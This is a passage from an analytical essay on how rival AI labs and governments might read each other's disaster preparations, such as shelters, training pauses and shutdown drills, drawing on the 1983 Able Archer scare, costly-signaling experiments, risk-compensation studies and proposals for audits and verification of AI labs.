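The NATO exercise came at a bad time. On September 1 a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and Reagan had called it "an act of barbarism". The first Pershing II missiles were due within weeks. According to a British intelligence report that the National Security Archive (2025) republished, NATO also used new message formats that year and, in messages sent before the exercise, moved forces on paper from normal readiness to full alert. Earlier exercises had started with the forces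 already on alert, but a listener in 1983 would have heard NATO going through the steps toward war.

American signals intelligence reported that a Soviet air army had gone on alert and was preparing for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, advised against raising American readiness in response. As he retired in January 1989, he wrote a memo asking what might have happened if American forces had been put on alert as a precaution. CIA officials who reviewed the memo accepted that another officer might have recommended such an alert, and that the consequences could have been serious.

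The best-known account of Soviet fear came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. He reported that on November 8 or 9 Moscow sent its stations an urgent telegram in which it wrongly said that American forces in Europe had gone on alert. One explanation Moscow gave was that the countdown to a nuclear attack had begun.

In May 1984 US intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of imminent war. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, reopened the question after reading Perroots's memo. Its February 1990 report, based on more than 75 interviews, found that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The board had "little doubt" that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets, and thought that some Soviet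 forces had been preparing to preempt or counter a NATO strike. It admitted, though, that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge.

Miles thinks the danger is largely a myth. He argues that most accounts of it lead back to Gordievsky, whose telegram has never turned up in the archives. East German and Czechoslovak records show that Warsaw Pact officers knew what the exercise was. The Czechoslovak report covered it in little more than a page. An East German report noted that the rehearsal of nuclear war did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. The Stasi also had a spy at NATO headquarters, who reported no sign that NATO was preparing for war.

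The Soviet leadership's conduct supports Miles. The Politburo held an emergency meeting after the airliner was shot down, but at its first meeting after Able Archer it discussed only domestic matters. The Soviet alert ended on November 9, just as the exercise reached the nuclear stage. A government that expected the exercise to hide an attack would have been very unlikely to end its alert at that point.

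Some of Miles's evidence is weaker because it comes from former Soviet officials who denied any panic and may not have wanted to admit that they had misjudged an exercise. The KGB's archives remain closed to most historians. Perroots's evidence about the air army came from American signals intelligence and did not depend on Gordievsky. Miles explains the alert as a normal response to large NATO exercises, but that doesn't fully account for preparations to use nuclear weapons immediately.

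A Soviet General Staff officer wrote in a February 1984 analysis that it had been "difficult to catch the difference" between NATO's 1983 exercises and preparations for a large attack. The remark referred to the whole year's exercises, not just Able Archer, and the officer had an incentive to stress the threat.

Most likely, some Soviet commanders took the Able Archer exercise seriously enough to raise their readiness, while the country's top leaders did not expect an attack. Fischer believed that Soviet fears in the early 1980s were real, but even he thought the exercise made more of an impression in the White House than in the Kremlin. There was still some danger, because two air forces could have responded to each other's alerts before their leaders sorted out the mistake.

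### How much depended on prior beliefs

Observers in both episodes tended to interpret preparations according to what they already believed about the other side, most clearly in the dispute over Soviet shelters. Nitze and Pipes already thought Moscow was seeking superiority, and they saw the shelters as part of a plan to win a war. The CIA's analysts judged that the program could not give Soviet leaders enough confidence to start a war. But the two camps also disagreed about the facts, including how quickly industry could recover, so their different beliefs about Soviet aims explain only part of the dispute.

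The most extreme example comes from Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, who recalled that Reagan saw two possible explanations for the Soviet war scare. Either the Soviets were paranoid in ways the Americans could not let bother them, or they were faking fear to influence American policy. Both explanations implied that Washington should ignore the scare. If Reagan had always reasoned this way, no amount of Soviet fear could have changed his mind.

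Reagan's diary suggests he was more open than that. On November 18, 1983, he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. Other documents from the National Security Archive show that he later wondered whether they were simply scared of the United States and said he would like to discuss it with them face to face.

East German officials were deeply suspicious of NATO but still understood Able Archer correctly, largely because they had a spy inside NATO. The Soviet General Staff also overcame its suspicions in September 1983, when a satellite warning system wrongly reported a mass launch of American missiles. The officer on duty decided it was a false alarm, and his superiors accepted his judgment at once.

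The historical evidence therefore strongly supports the claim that beliefs shape interpretation when information is scarce, but only weakly supports the broader claim that observers see only what they expect. Experiments that give everyone the same facts are a better test of how much beliefs matter. If scarce information has the same effect in AI, prior beliefs should influence a lab that hires from its rivals less than they influence a foreign ministry that relies on headlines.

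### Sudden and standing preparations

The KGB's list suggests that sudden preparations are more alarming than ones that have existed for years. Americans had owned fallout shelters for two decades by 1984, so the KGB could not tell whether war was near from the existence of a shelter, though somebody clearing one out might have been a sign.

But the list is better evidence of what the KGB thought worth watching than of what frightened it. Any service trying to predict an attack has to focus on changes, because it can't use constant conditions to judge whether the attack will come this week. The surviving list also dates from after Able Archer, so it doesn't show which signs worried the KGB during the exercise.

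Slow, permanent preparations also caused plenty of alarm. The Soviets had been building shelters for decades when Nitze wrote about them. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shield the United States from missiles, which he privately thought might take 20 years or more. Four days later Andropov, by then Soviet leader, accused him of looking for the best way to start a nuclear war and win it. Able Archer involved much more sudden activity, but the Politburo apparently ignored it, probably in part because NATO held the exercise every autumn.

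The two kinds of preparation seem to cause different fears. A shelter program or missile shield makes a rival worry about what the other side will dare to do in ten years, and governments respond with budgets and directives. A sudden move makes the rival worry about tomorrow, and an air force can respond within hours. This difference in speed is fairly well supported, since Carter's directive took a year of review and the Soviet air alert took days at most, but there is only weak evidence that sudden preparations frighten people more.

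For an AI lab, remote land that employees bought years ago would be a standing preparation. It might affect a rival's long-term opinion of the lab, but the rival would learn little from it about the lab's current activity. If the lab's leaders all canceled their trips and left for that land in the same week, a foreign intelligence service would have much more reason to react at once. A training pause is sudden too, and if several labs stopped together without explanation, an outsider might interpret it as restraint or as a sign that something had gone badly wrong.

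A lab can reduce this kind of misunderstanding by making its rehearsals routine and telling others about them. In the spring of 1984, some American officials thought Washington should warn Moscow before future nuclear exercises. A lab that runs unannounced shutdown drills could likewise tell rivals and governments to expect one every few months.

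## Experiments on reading signals and on feeling protected

Khrushchev saw the shelters alongside the troops in the summer of 1961, so we can't know what he would have thought of the shelters alone. Experiments can isolate a single detail like this, but only on a small scale. Political scientists have used them to study how people judge a foreign country's costly acts. Psychologists and economists have used experiments and accident records to study whether people who feel protected take more risks.

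### Cheap and expensive threats

An experiment by Quek comes closest to the case of a shelter. It tested reducible costs alongside three other kinds of cost. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, read about a territorial dispute in which Country X threatened war if Country Z did not withdraw. They were told how costly the threat was to X, from 0 (costless) to 10 (extremely costly), and rated how likely X was to carry it out, from 0 to 6.

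Quek randomly assigned each person to one kind of cost. X had already paid sunk costs, and would pay hand-tying costs only if it backed down. It would pay installment costs over time whatever it did. In this experiment, X could fully recover reducible costs if it went to war.

| Kind of cost | Average score at cost 0 | Average score at cost 2 | Average score at cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
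| Hand-tying | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Small sunk, hand-tying or installment costs did not make X's threat more credible. The scores fell slightly, but by amounts that could be due to chance. High sunk costs and high hand-tying costs did make the threat more credible, but the difference between high installment costs and no cost was not statistically significant. Only reducible costs increased credibility at both the small and high levels.

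If people judge AI labs in the same way, even a modest bunker could persuade them that a lab means to build a dangerous system, because a bunker is most useful to a lab that does. But the bunker should be weaker evidence of intent than the reducible cost in the experiment. X got its money back simply by going to war, while a lab that builds a dangerous system gets nothing back from its bunker unless a disaster follows and the bunker works.

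Quek's scores at cost 0 are another reason for caution. X's average score ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on how Quek described the cost, even though X incurred no cost in any of these versions. That gap is larger than the effect of a high sunk cost. Reducible costs also had the lowest score at cost 0, and at cost 10 they scored about the same as hand-tying costs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a small reducible cost matters, but weaker evidence that reducible costs persuade people better than other kinds.

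Quek also found reducible costs in the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy announced the evacuation of American families from the Guantanamo naval base, and Soviet military intelligence reported that US hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties. The hospital report reached Khrushchev just before he wrote to propose a peaceful settlement on October 26, 1962. But he had also just learned that American forces had gone on higher alert and that, according to an American journalist, an intervention in Cuba was close, so the hospital report may have added little to these other warnings.

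If they did matter, they helped persuade Khrushchev to back down. A rival AI lab might react differently to evidence that its competitor would go ahead. Khrushchev could avoid a war by making a deal, but a lab considering whether to slow down has no assurance that its competitor would do the same, so it may speed up instead.

### When the sender expects too much

A lab that spends money on precautions may overestimate how much its rivals will infer from them. In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek (2016) ran three experiments in which some players could pay a sunk cost to support a threat. Quek randomly gave some of these players high resolve, and they were more likely to pay, as costly signaling theory predicts. The players who received the threats were no more likely to back down when the sender had paid.

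Threats that cost nothing already deterred 51 percent of the people who received them in an online version of the game and 56 percent in a laboratory version at MIT. The sunk cost in these games was only 2 on the ten-point scale, a level that also had no effect in the 2017 experiment. A much larger sunk cost might have had an effect.

OpenAI's August pause may have had the same problem, because the company knew far better than its competitors what it had lost. The competitors did not clearly respond, which fits Quek's finding, but they may instead have noticed the loss and had no reason to change their plans.

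People can also give effort too much credit. In an experiment in *Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley, 2024), recipients trusted promises more often when they took more effort to make, although the senders who had worked harder were not significantly more trustworthy. When asked directly, the recipients did not say they believed that promises that took more effort were more reliable. An elaborate safety document could similarly win a lab trust it has not earned.

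Outside the laboratory, it can be hard to tell whether an apparent sacrifice was meant as a signal. Altman and Quek (2024) argue that governments often have other reasons for such acts, including improving their military position or paying early for part of a possible war. OpenAI's pauses followed security failures, so they too may not have been meant as signals.

### Hawks, doves and members of parliament

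Most of these participants had no experience of government, but Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, also tested politicians. Their survey experiment included 89 current and former members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, as well as members of the Israeli public. Hand-tying and sunk-cost signals each made a country look more resolved to both groups.

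The politicians differed in how credible they found the signals, and their views on foreign policy explained the differences better than their military or political experience did. This suggests that a government cannot rely on experienced officials to judge a foreign lab independently of their foreign policy views.

*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) studied reassurance instead of threats, using two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 agreement to limit Iran's nuclear program. The people who had needed the least reassurance changed their minds most, although costly concessions should have done most to reassure people who distrusted Iran. As a result, hawks and doves disagreed more after learning about the same concessions.

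A lab may struggle to calm a suspicious rival by pausing. People who already trust the lab may see the pause as proof they were right, while its critics explain it away. The experiments concerned a country that many Americans had regarded as an enemy for decades, so the split might be smaller between two labs whose researchers know one another.

Observers may also find bad news about a rival easier to believe than good news. In *Quick on the Draw*, Kim (2022) ran a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans. Respondents took the mobilization of a small part of a foreign army as credible evidence of hostility, but did not take the withdrawal of even a large part as credible evidence of goodwill.

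If people judge labs this way, a few employees' search for remote land could do more damage than a large safety program could repair. But a private refuge, unlike a mobilized army, isn't directed at anyone, and Kim's experiment cannot show whether people would consider it a hostile act at all.

### Why saying "it's only defensive" may not help

A lab accused of preparing to take a dangerous gamble would probably reply that its precautions threaten nobody. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tested replies of this kind on the American and Chinese publics. They ran matching survey experiments in both countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023, prompting people to think about things that theorists expect to reduce fear.

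Separate prompts covered whether observers can tell defensive measures from offensive ones, trade between the two countries, nuclear weapons, and the way each side's precautions frighten the other. None of them easily reduced the sense of threat. A few sentences in a survey are a weaker treatment than years of inspections or diplomacy, so the result is mostly evidence against relying on reassuring statements alone.

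Another common suggestion is that rivals should try to see the situation from the other side. Abbe (2026), who reviewed the psychology of American and Chinese misperceptions for US policymakers, treats this as a possible remedy with its own risks. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, summarizes experiments in which Kertzer, Brutger and Quek found such a risk among American and Chinese participants. When participants tried to take the other side's perspective after seeing an action, some favored escalation and others favored backing off, depending on what they already believed about the adversary.

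That makes sense if people base the adversary they imagine on what they already believe about it. They may already believe that Beijing is frightened, or that it wants to dominate Asia and is looking for an opportunity.

Landau-Wells's own experiment tested how accurate such guesses are. Half of 839 participants in the United States rated the harms they associated with climate change or illegal immigration, such as physical injury or financial loss. The other half guessed how people who worried about the issue would answer. Landau-Wells counted a guess as accurate if it fell within the range of plausible answers from the worried participants, and compared the results with random answers.

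People who saw as much danger in the issue as the worried group guessed better than chance. Those who saw little danger were right less often than random guessing would be, although their wrong guesses were closer to the truth than random ones. They had apparently tried but had the wrong idea of what a worried person is like. Shared politics did not explain the difference, and thinking about the worried group's emotions first helped little.

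This fits Washington's response to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. The White House aides who thought it was a political maneuver did not share his fear of AI, and Landau-Wells's results suggest that people without that fear will struggle to guess why an engineer wants to quit or buy remote land. Rival researchers who share the fear should guess better. On this evidence, a story about a shelter is most likely to confuse officials who think the danger is imaginary.

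Feeling powerful may not make observers calmer either. *The Damocles Delusion* reports an American experiment in which people perceived more threat when power was rising than when it was declining. In US foreign policy documents from the Cold War, it also finds that officials' sense of American power was associated with greater perceived threat from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. The documents alone can't establish which caused which, but the experiment supports the idea that power can increase fear. The leading lab, or its home country, might therefore be quicker to see danger in a competitor's precautions than its lead would suggest.

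### Seat belts, go-karts and stock cars

A refuge could also make its owners bolder, whatever outsiders think of it. The longest debate about this kind of moral hazard is about car safety. In the 1960s the United States began requiring carmakers to install seat belts, padded dashboards and other safety devices. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without them, but the economist Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths.

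Peltzman compared actual deaths with the number he would have expected from earlier trends. Nationally, fewer people seemed to be dying inside cars, but more pedestrians were dying and there were more nonfatal accidents. He thought drivers who felt safer were driving more dangerously. The idea that people respond to protection by taking more risk became known as the Peltzman effect. However, his comparison of states did not show the same shift of deaths from drivers to pedestrians, and his main result depended on predicting how many people would have died without the rules.

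Cohen and Einav had better data for *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003). They used data on seat belt use in every US state to estimate its effect on deaths. They found that belts saved lives overall, although fewer than the government's road safety agency had estimated, and found no significant evidence that belts made people drive carelessly.

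Smaller studies have sometimes found the effect. In *An Experimental Test of Risk Compensation* (1988), Streff and Geller had 56 people drive go-karts around a track with or without a belt. Drivers with belts went no faster on average than drivers without them. But people who started without a belt and then put one on sped up more than people who had worn one throughout, which suggests that the change in protection mattered more than the protection itself.

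Professional racing is closer to the AI race, because drivers compete for money and prestige and gain by taking risks. In *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007), Sobel and Nesbit studied individual drivers in NASCAR, the American stock car series. As the cars became safer, the drivers drove more recklessly, but injuries still fell overall.

Research on cyclists gives much less support to the Peltzman effect. *Bicycle Helmets and Risky Behaviour* (Esmaeilikia et al., 2019) reviewed 23 studies, 18 of which gave no support to the idea that helmets encourage risk-taking. Three had mixed results, and the two that supported the idea came from the same laboratory.

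Hedlund's *Risky Business* (2000) offers a sensible explanation for the disagreement. People are more likely to offset a safety measure if they notice it, if it affects them, and if they have both a reason and the freedom to take more risk. A racing driver meets these conditions more fully than someone cycling to the shops.

The head of a leading lab who owned a refuge would also meet most of these conditions. The owner would know about the refuge, have some control over the lab's pace, and stand to gain a great deal by winning the race. It is less clear that the refuge would make someone who fears superhuman AI feel much safer. A junior engineer with a cabin has far less power over the lab's decisions, so the cabin could hardly make the lab more reckless.

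Even if a working halt mechanism tempts researchers into riskier training, the NASCAR results suggest that the added risk need not cancel out the harm it prevents. But if a shelter for insiders makes a lab's leaders bolder, everyone outside faces more risk with no added protection, much like the pedestrians in Peltzman's account.

### When a fallback sounds frightening

Climate researchers have also worried about moral hazard. Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Critics fear that people who learn about it will stop trying to cut emissions.

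Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz tested whether learning about a technological fallback makes people do less to limit climate change in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (2016). More than 650 people in Germany could spend money on offsetting carbon emissions, and some of them first learned about spraying particles into the atmosphere. Those who had learned about it offset more than those who had not. The data suggested that they saw the technology itself as a threat.

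A drastic fallback can therefore have the opposite of the effect Peltzman described. People may infer that the situation is serious if anyone is considering dimming the sun, or they may want to make sure nobody ever has to try it. Merk and colleagues' evidence fits the second explanation slightly better because it points to fear of the technology, but either would lead people to make more effort.

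People's reactions to a fallback also depend on how it is described. In *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*, Raimi and colleagues (2019) gave Americans different descriptions of geoengineering. Those who read that it was a major solution worried less about climate change and became less supportive of cutting emissions. Describing it as disastrous also reduced support for cutting emissions, which is hard to reconcile with the German result. Describing it as a partial solution reduced support less. The declines were fairly small.

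News of a bunker could affect the public the way the spraying affected Merk and colleagues' participants. Few people will feel safer because an AI researcher has somewhere to hide, and many may conclude that the danger is real and demand stricter rules. A kill switch is more likely to reassure people, especially if a company describes it as the answer to losing control of a model. In that case, voters might care less about other safeguards.

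These studies are a poor guide to how a lab's own leaders would respond. The German participants did not stand to get rich from extra emissions, and the fallback would have affected everyone on Earth, whereas a private refuge belongs to the people who profit from going faster. The leaders and their rivals have also been thinking about AI disasters for years, so they would learn much less about the danger from a fallback than the public would.

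### Simulated AI races

Unlike the surveys, wargames have a group of people make a series of decisions while competitors react. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) describes a wargame called Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and AI companies as the technology becomes more powerful. The paper draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years.

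The facilitators repeatedly saw racing make the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements, but the agreements were hard to keep, and a sudden crisis could change the course of a game. Cybersecurity also mattered a lot. These observations are useful for understanding how competition feels to the players, but they are the facilitators' impressions. The games were not a controlled experiment comparing teams that learned of a rival's shelter or training pause with otherwise identical teams that did not.

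None of these experiments tested how a lab with its own money and prestige at stake would respond to a rival's preparations. Quek's participants judged an imaginary country, and the Knesset members judged military resolve. The racing drivers had something to lose, but Sobel and Nesbit studied how they responded to their own protection, not how they interpreted a competitor's.

Real stakes could shift the results in either direction. A lab that might lose billions of dollars by misjudging a competitor has good reason to check a rumor before acting on it. But its leaders also have a reason to believe whatever justifies the plan they already prefer. An executive who wants to start a training run early may find a rival's bunker alarming, while one who wants more time for testing may give as much weight to the rival's pause.

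## When a preparation tells an observer something: signaling theory

Signaling theory describes what a careful observer could reasonably conclude from an act. People in experiments sometimes depart from this, trusting an act that proves nothing or ignoring one that required a large sacrifice. The theory's basic condition comes from the economist Michael Spence's work on how employers choose among job applicants they don't know.

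### Who would find it cheap

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers an employer who can't tell which applicants are productive but can see how much education they have. In its example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers 2. Less productive workers spend 1 in money and effort on each unit of education, and more productive workers spend half as much.

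Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. A less productive worker who got the education would have 0.5 left after paying for it, so they would do better to skip it and earn 1. A more productive worker would have 1.25 left, so they would do better to get it. The employer can therefore tell the two groups apart, even if the education taught them nothing useful. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has the same effect. But if education cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

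For an AI lab, the hidden quality might be whether its leaders would stop if the work became too dangerous. Remote land costs the same whoever buys it, but people who are afraid of AI expect to get more out of it, so buying it helps to show who is afraid. It is much weaker evidence of who would stop, because someone who would happily stop but expects other labs to continue has just as much use for a refuge as someone who wouldn't. The buyer doesn't need to intend any message, just as Spence's applicants don't have to think of themselves as signaling.

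A halt mechanism is useful both to a cautious lab and to a reckless one that wants to recover quickly from its accidents, so an observer learns little from seeing that a lab has one. The observer learns more when a lab uses it, because the lab most eager to win loses most by stopping a promising run. A long pause could meet Spence's condition for the same reason. But a lab loses little by pausing if it is short of chips, is comfortably ahead or, like OpenAI, has a security failure to fix anyway.

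Spence's employers also see how their new workers perform and can correct their beliefs before the next round of hiring, but a lab that hurries because it has misread a rival's bunker may never find out that it was wrong.

### Promises, payments and leaks

Fearon applied this reasoning to foreign policy by distinguishing sunk-cost signals from hand-tying signals. As Quek quotes him, a sunk cost doesn't change how attractive fighting is compared with giving in, whereas tying hands makes giving in less attractive. A president who promises on television to defend an ally has tied their hands, because voters may punish a retreat. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, because a signal persuades only if sending it would leave a bluffer worse off.

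Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating signaling from commitment, which scholars had often confused. Money a lab has already spent can show what the lab wants. A promise that would hurt the lab to break also changes what the lab will want to do later.

Real preparations often cost money up front and also change how the preparer would fare in a crisis. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) pointed out that a government that mobilizes its army has to pay for it whatever happens, and also becomes more likely to win a war. When he included both effects in one model, bluffing became possible again. Shelters and halt mechanisms are similar, because they cost money now and could make a dangerous project look more bearable. A rival therefore can't assume that a lab that has paid for one has revealed its true intentions.

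The hand-tying signals that labs send are weak for the simpler reason that labs control their own commitments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) found that AI companies define the risks in their voluntary commitments, choose the tests, interpret the results, and can revise the commitments alone. Anthropic revised its commitments in February 2026, when it softened its promise to pause.

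Jervis was more interested in evidence that an actor can't easily control. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), he applied the sociologist Erving Goffman's work on how people present themselves in everyday life to bargaining between states, according to *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*. Spence borrowed Jervis's terms "signal" and "index" but used "index" for traits people can't change at will, such as age. Jervis's definition suits AI labs better because it only requires an index to be hard to fake. A lab's stock of chips is an index in this sense, while its statement about how quickly it can halt a model is a signal until someone outside the lab has timed the halt.

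A leaked private plan looks like an index because nobody meant outsiders to see it. But it would stop being one if companies learned that their rivals trusted leaks, because they could then leak plans on purpose. White House aides already suspected something similar when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. A leak may also reveal only one person's beliefs. Ilya Sutskever's remark about a bunker is decent evidence of what he expected in 2023, but much weaker evidence of what OpenAI planned.

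Leaders may give leaks too much weight. *In the Eye of the Beholder*, by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, argues that policymakers sometimes ignore costly signals in favor of vivid, personal information, while intelligence agencies usually focus on an adversary's weapons. If the same is true of AI, a minister may focus on a leaked story about a lab's bunker while intelligence analysts focus on how many chips the lab has.

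### One shelter, several explanations

An observer who is sure that a lab's staff have a shelter still has to work out why, and a rival should respond differently to each explanation. If the staff simply think AI is dangerous, the rival has a reason to recheck its own models, which probably carry similar risks. If they expect a breakthrough soon, the rival will be tempted to speed up, and a foreign government might consider sabotage. If they have a shelter because the lab will carry on whatever happens, the rival would waste its time proposing a joint pause, and might either ask the government to restrain every lab or stop restraining itself.

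An observer can't tell from the shelter alone which explanation is right, because it fits all of them. They would need other evidence, such as whether the same people are lobbying for a slowdown, or whether the lab has just bought far more computing power than its products need.

Pauses are ambiguous signals too. When OpenAI slowed work on Astra because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities, it gave rivals evidence of caution but also told them roughly how capable the model was. Any policy that requires a lab to stop at a certain level of ability has this side effect. A competitor that cares mainly about winning could treat the stop as evidence of the lab's progress.

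### Working out the odds

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much a preparation should change an observer's beliefs. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a lab is about to make a breakthrough. Suppose also that labs visibly prepare for disaster 50 percent of the time when a breakthrough is imminent, and 10 percent of the time when it isn't. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

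In 100 hypothetical situations of this kind, a breakthrough is imminent in 20, and the lab prepares in 10 of those. It also prepares in 8 of the other 80. The rival would therefore see 18 preparations, 10 of them (about 56 percent) when a breakthrough is imminent.

Now suppose that labs prepare 40 percent of the time even without a breakthrough. The rival would see 32 preparations without a breakthrough and the same 10 with one. The chance that a lab seen preparing has made a breakthrough would then be 10 in 42, or about 24 percent.

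| How often labs prepare when no breakthrough is near | Chance of a breakthrough if the rival sees a preparation | Chance if the rival sees none |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 12% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% |

How much an observer learns from a preparation depends on how much more often labs prepare when a breakthrough is near than when one isn't. In the first row they prepare five times as often, and in the second only 1.25 times as often.

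The starting belief matters as well. On the first row's assumptions, a foreign ministry that had put the chance at 2 percent would raise it to about 9 percent, while one that had put it at 50 percent would raise it to 83 percent. The two ministries could disagree sharply about what the preparation meant even if both had reasoned correctly.

Other errors are easier to avoid. If an observer treats two articles about the same bunker as independent evidence, their estimate rises from 56 percent to 86 percent. The American stories about day-after exercises made this mistake easy, because they all relied on one Axios report. An observer should also allow for false stories. If the press reported every real preparation, but also reported one 20 percent of the time when there was none, a bunker story would justify an estimate of only about 35 percent.

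By the same arithmetic, routine preparations should alarm observers less than sudden ones. A lab that holds regular shutdown drills will hold them whether or not a breakthrough is near, so a drill barely changes the odds an observer should put on one. A sudden departure of senior staff could change those odds a great deal.

Publishing a preparation makes it less worrying because rivals can see how common it is, when it began and what reason the lab gave. A hidden preparation that comes to light is more worrying, particularly if the lab normally publishes its preparations, because observers will wonder why it made an exception. But employees have ordinary reasons for not telling strangers where they own a house, so secrecy about a private cabin should worry observers less than secrecy about a company's emergency plan.

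A drill routine enough not to alarm rivals can't do much to reassure them either, and a lab could use one to disguise a real emergency, which is what the KGB feared about NATO exercises. The meaning of a preparation can also change over time. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) argues that a signal gets its meaning from how a community uses it. A published shutdown time might distinguish OpenAI while few other labs publish one, but observers would learn almost nothing about OpenAI's attitude from it if the law required every lab to publish one.

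### The study that angered Sam Altman

In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these ideas to AI in CSET's *Decoding Intentions*. They used the same four kinds of cost that Quek had tested in his experiments:

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | The study's examples in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tying | Later, if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
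| Sunk | At once | Licensing requirements, large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification, accounting for chips in data centers |
| Reducible | At once, but it can recover some of the cost | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

Some of these examples fit governments better than labs. A government may reveal something about its priorities by adopting a licensing rule, but a lab reveals little by obeying it, because its competitors have to obey it too.

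The study also compared OpenAI with Anthropic. In March 2023, OpenAI published a system card with its GPT-4 model, describing the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. Researchers found the card useful, but it was less effective as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety because the company had released ChatGPT four months earlier. After that release, competitors rushed to catch up, and Google created a "green lane" to get products through its reviews faster. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar. The study praised this as a way to avoid "frantic corner-cutting", in a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*.

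The release of ChatGPT is a much clearer case of one lab destabilizing the race than any bunker or pause, since Google cut short its safety reviews soon afterward. OpenAI had meant the release as a low-key research preview, not a message to Google. This suggests that labs respond more strongly to a competitor's products than to its safety documents, although a single case can't establish that.

Anthropic made a real sacrifice by delaying its product, but only until a competitor released one. The delay was therefore good evidence that Anthropic didn't want to start a rush, but weak evidence that it would stay out of one. A delayed product is also hard for outsiders to notice unless the company tells them.

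Toner was a member of OpenAI's board when the study came out, and Altman was furious. In an email reported by the New York Times, he wrote that the study was dangerous to the company, which the Federal Trade Commission was investigating at the time. Toner later said that Altman lied to other directors to get her removed, according to Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. The Decoder, relaying a New Yorker report, wrote that directors compared notes and found he had falsely claimed that some of them wanted her gone. Altman reportedly admitted to being "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone.

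The board fired Altman that November. The quarrel contributed, but it wasn't the main cause. Toner told an interviewer that the directors were already talking seriously about firing him. Sutskever confirmed in sworn testimony in 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*) that he had sent the independent directors a memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying".

Altman was back within five days, after pressure from Microsoft and OpenAI's staff, and Toner lost her seat. A rival could probably learn more about OpenAI from the fight than from the system card. The fight showed that a board with the legal power to remove the chief executive could not keep him out. It also illustrated what Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. A signal describes the people in charge today, but they may change their minds or soon be replaced. Any assurance the old board had given about OpenAI's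 caution would have lost most of its value within a week.

### Letting outsiders check

An observer who can't tell what a preparation means could ask someone with better access. In the earlier example, seeing the shelter raised the rival's estimate of the chance of a breakthrough to 56 percent. If an inspector who is right 90 percent of the time then reported that no breakthrough was near, that estimate should fall to about 12 percent, even though the shelter would still exist.

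*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a profession of independent auditors with secure access to labs' private information, so that the public doesn't have to rely on companies "grading their own homework". In September 2026 Amodei took a step toward this by promising outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026).

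Rosenbacke and colleagues want labs to go further and say exactly who can stop a system. They ask for a named person, a date when the arrangement took effect, a number that others can measure, and a stop that the lab has used or tested in front of independent observers. They call the authority to stop a system "a claim, not a fact" if it hasn't been tested this way. By this standard, rivals learned more from OpenAI's slow shutdown in September than they would have from an untested promise, since they at least found out how the system performed under pressure.

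Checking across borders is harder. Patell and Guest argue that a foreign government would need to know that the AI systems it has heard about can't or won't be used to overpower it, and that there are no secret ones. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking huge numbers of chips inside another country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes more than 20 ways to check whether a country is following agreed rules, grouped into six layers. But a gap in any part of the checking can undermine the whole scheme. For example, inspectors who examine every known data center will miss a violation in one they haven't found.

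Engineers might be able to build some commitments into AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes letting owners lock their chips to a set of rules for a fixed period. Even the owner couldn't cancel the lock, and others could verify that it was in place. Owners would agree to renew early, so a failure to renew would warn others while the old rules still applied. This would tie a lab's hands far more tightly than a safety policy on its website, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop.

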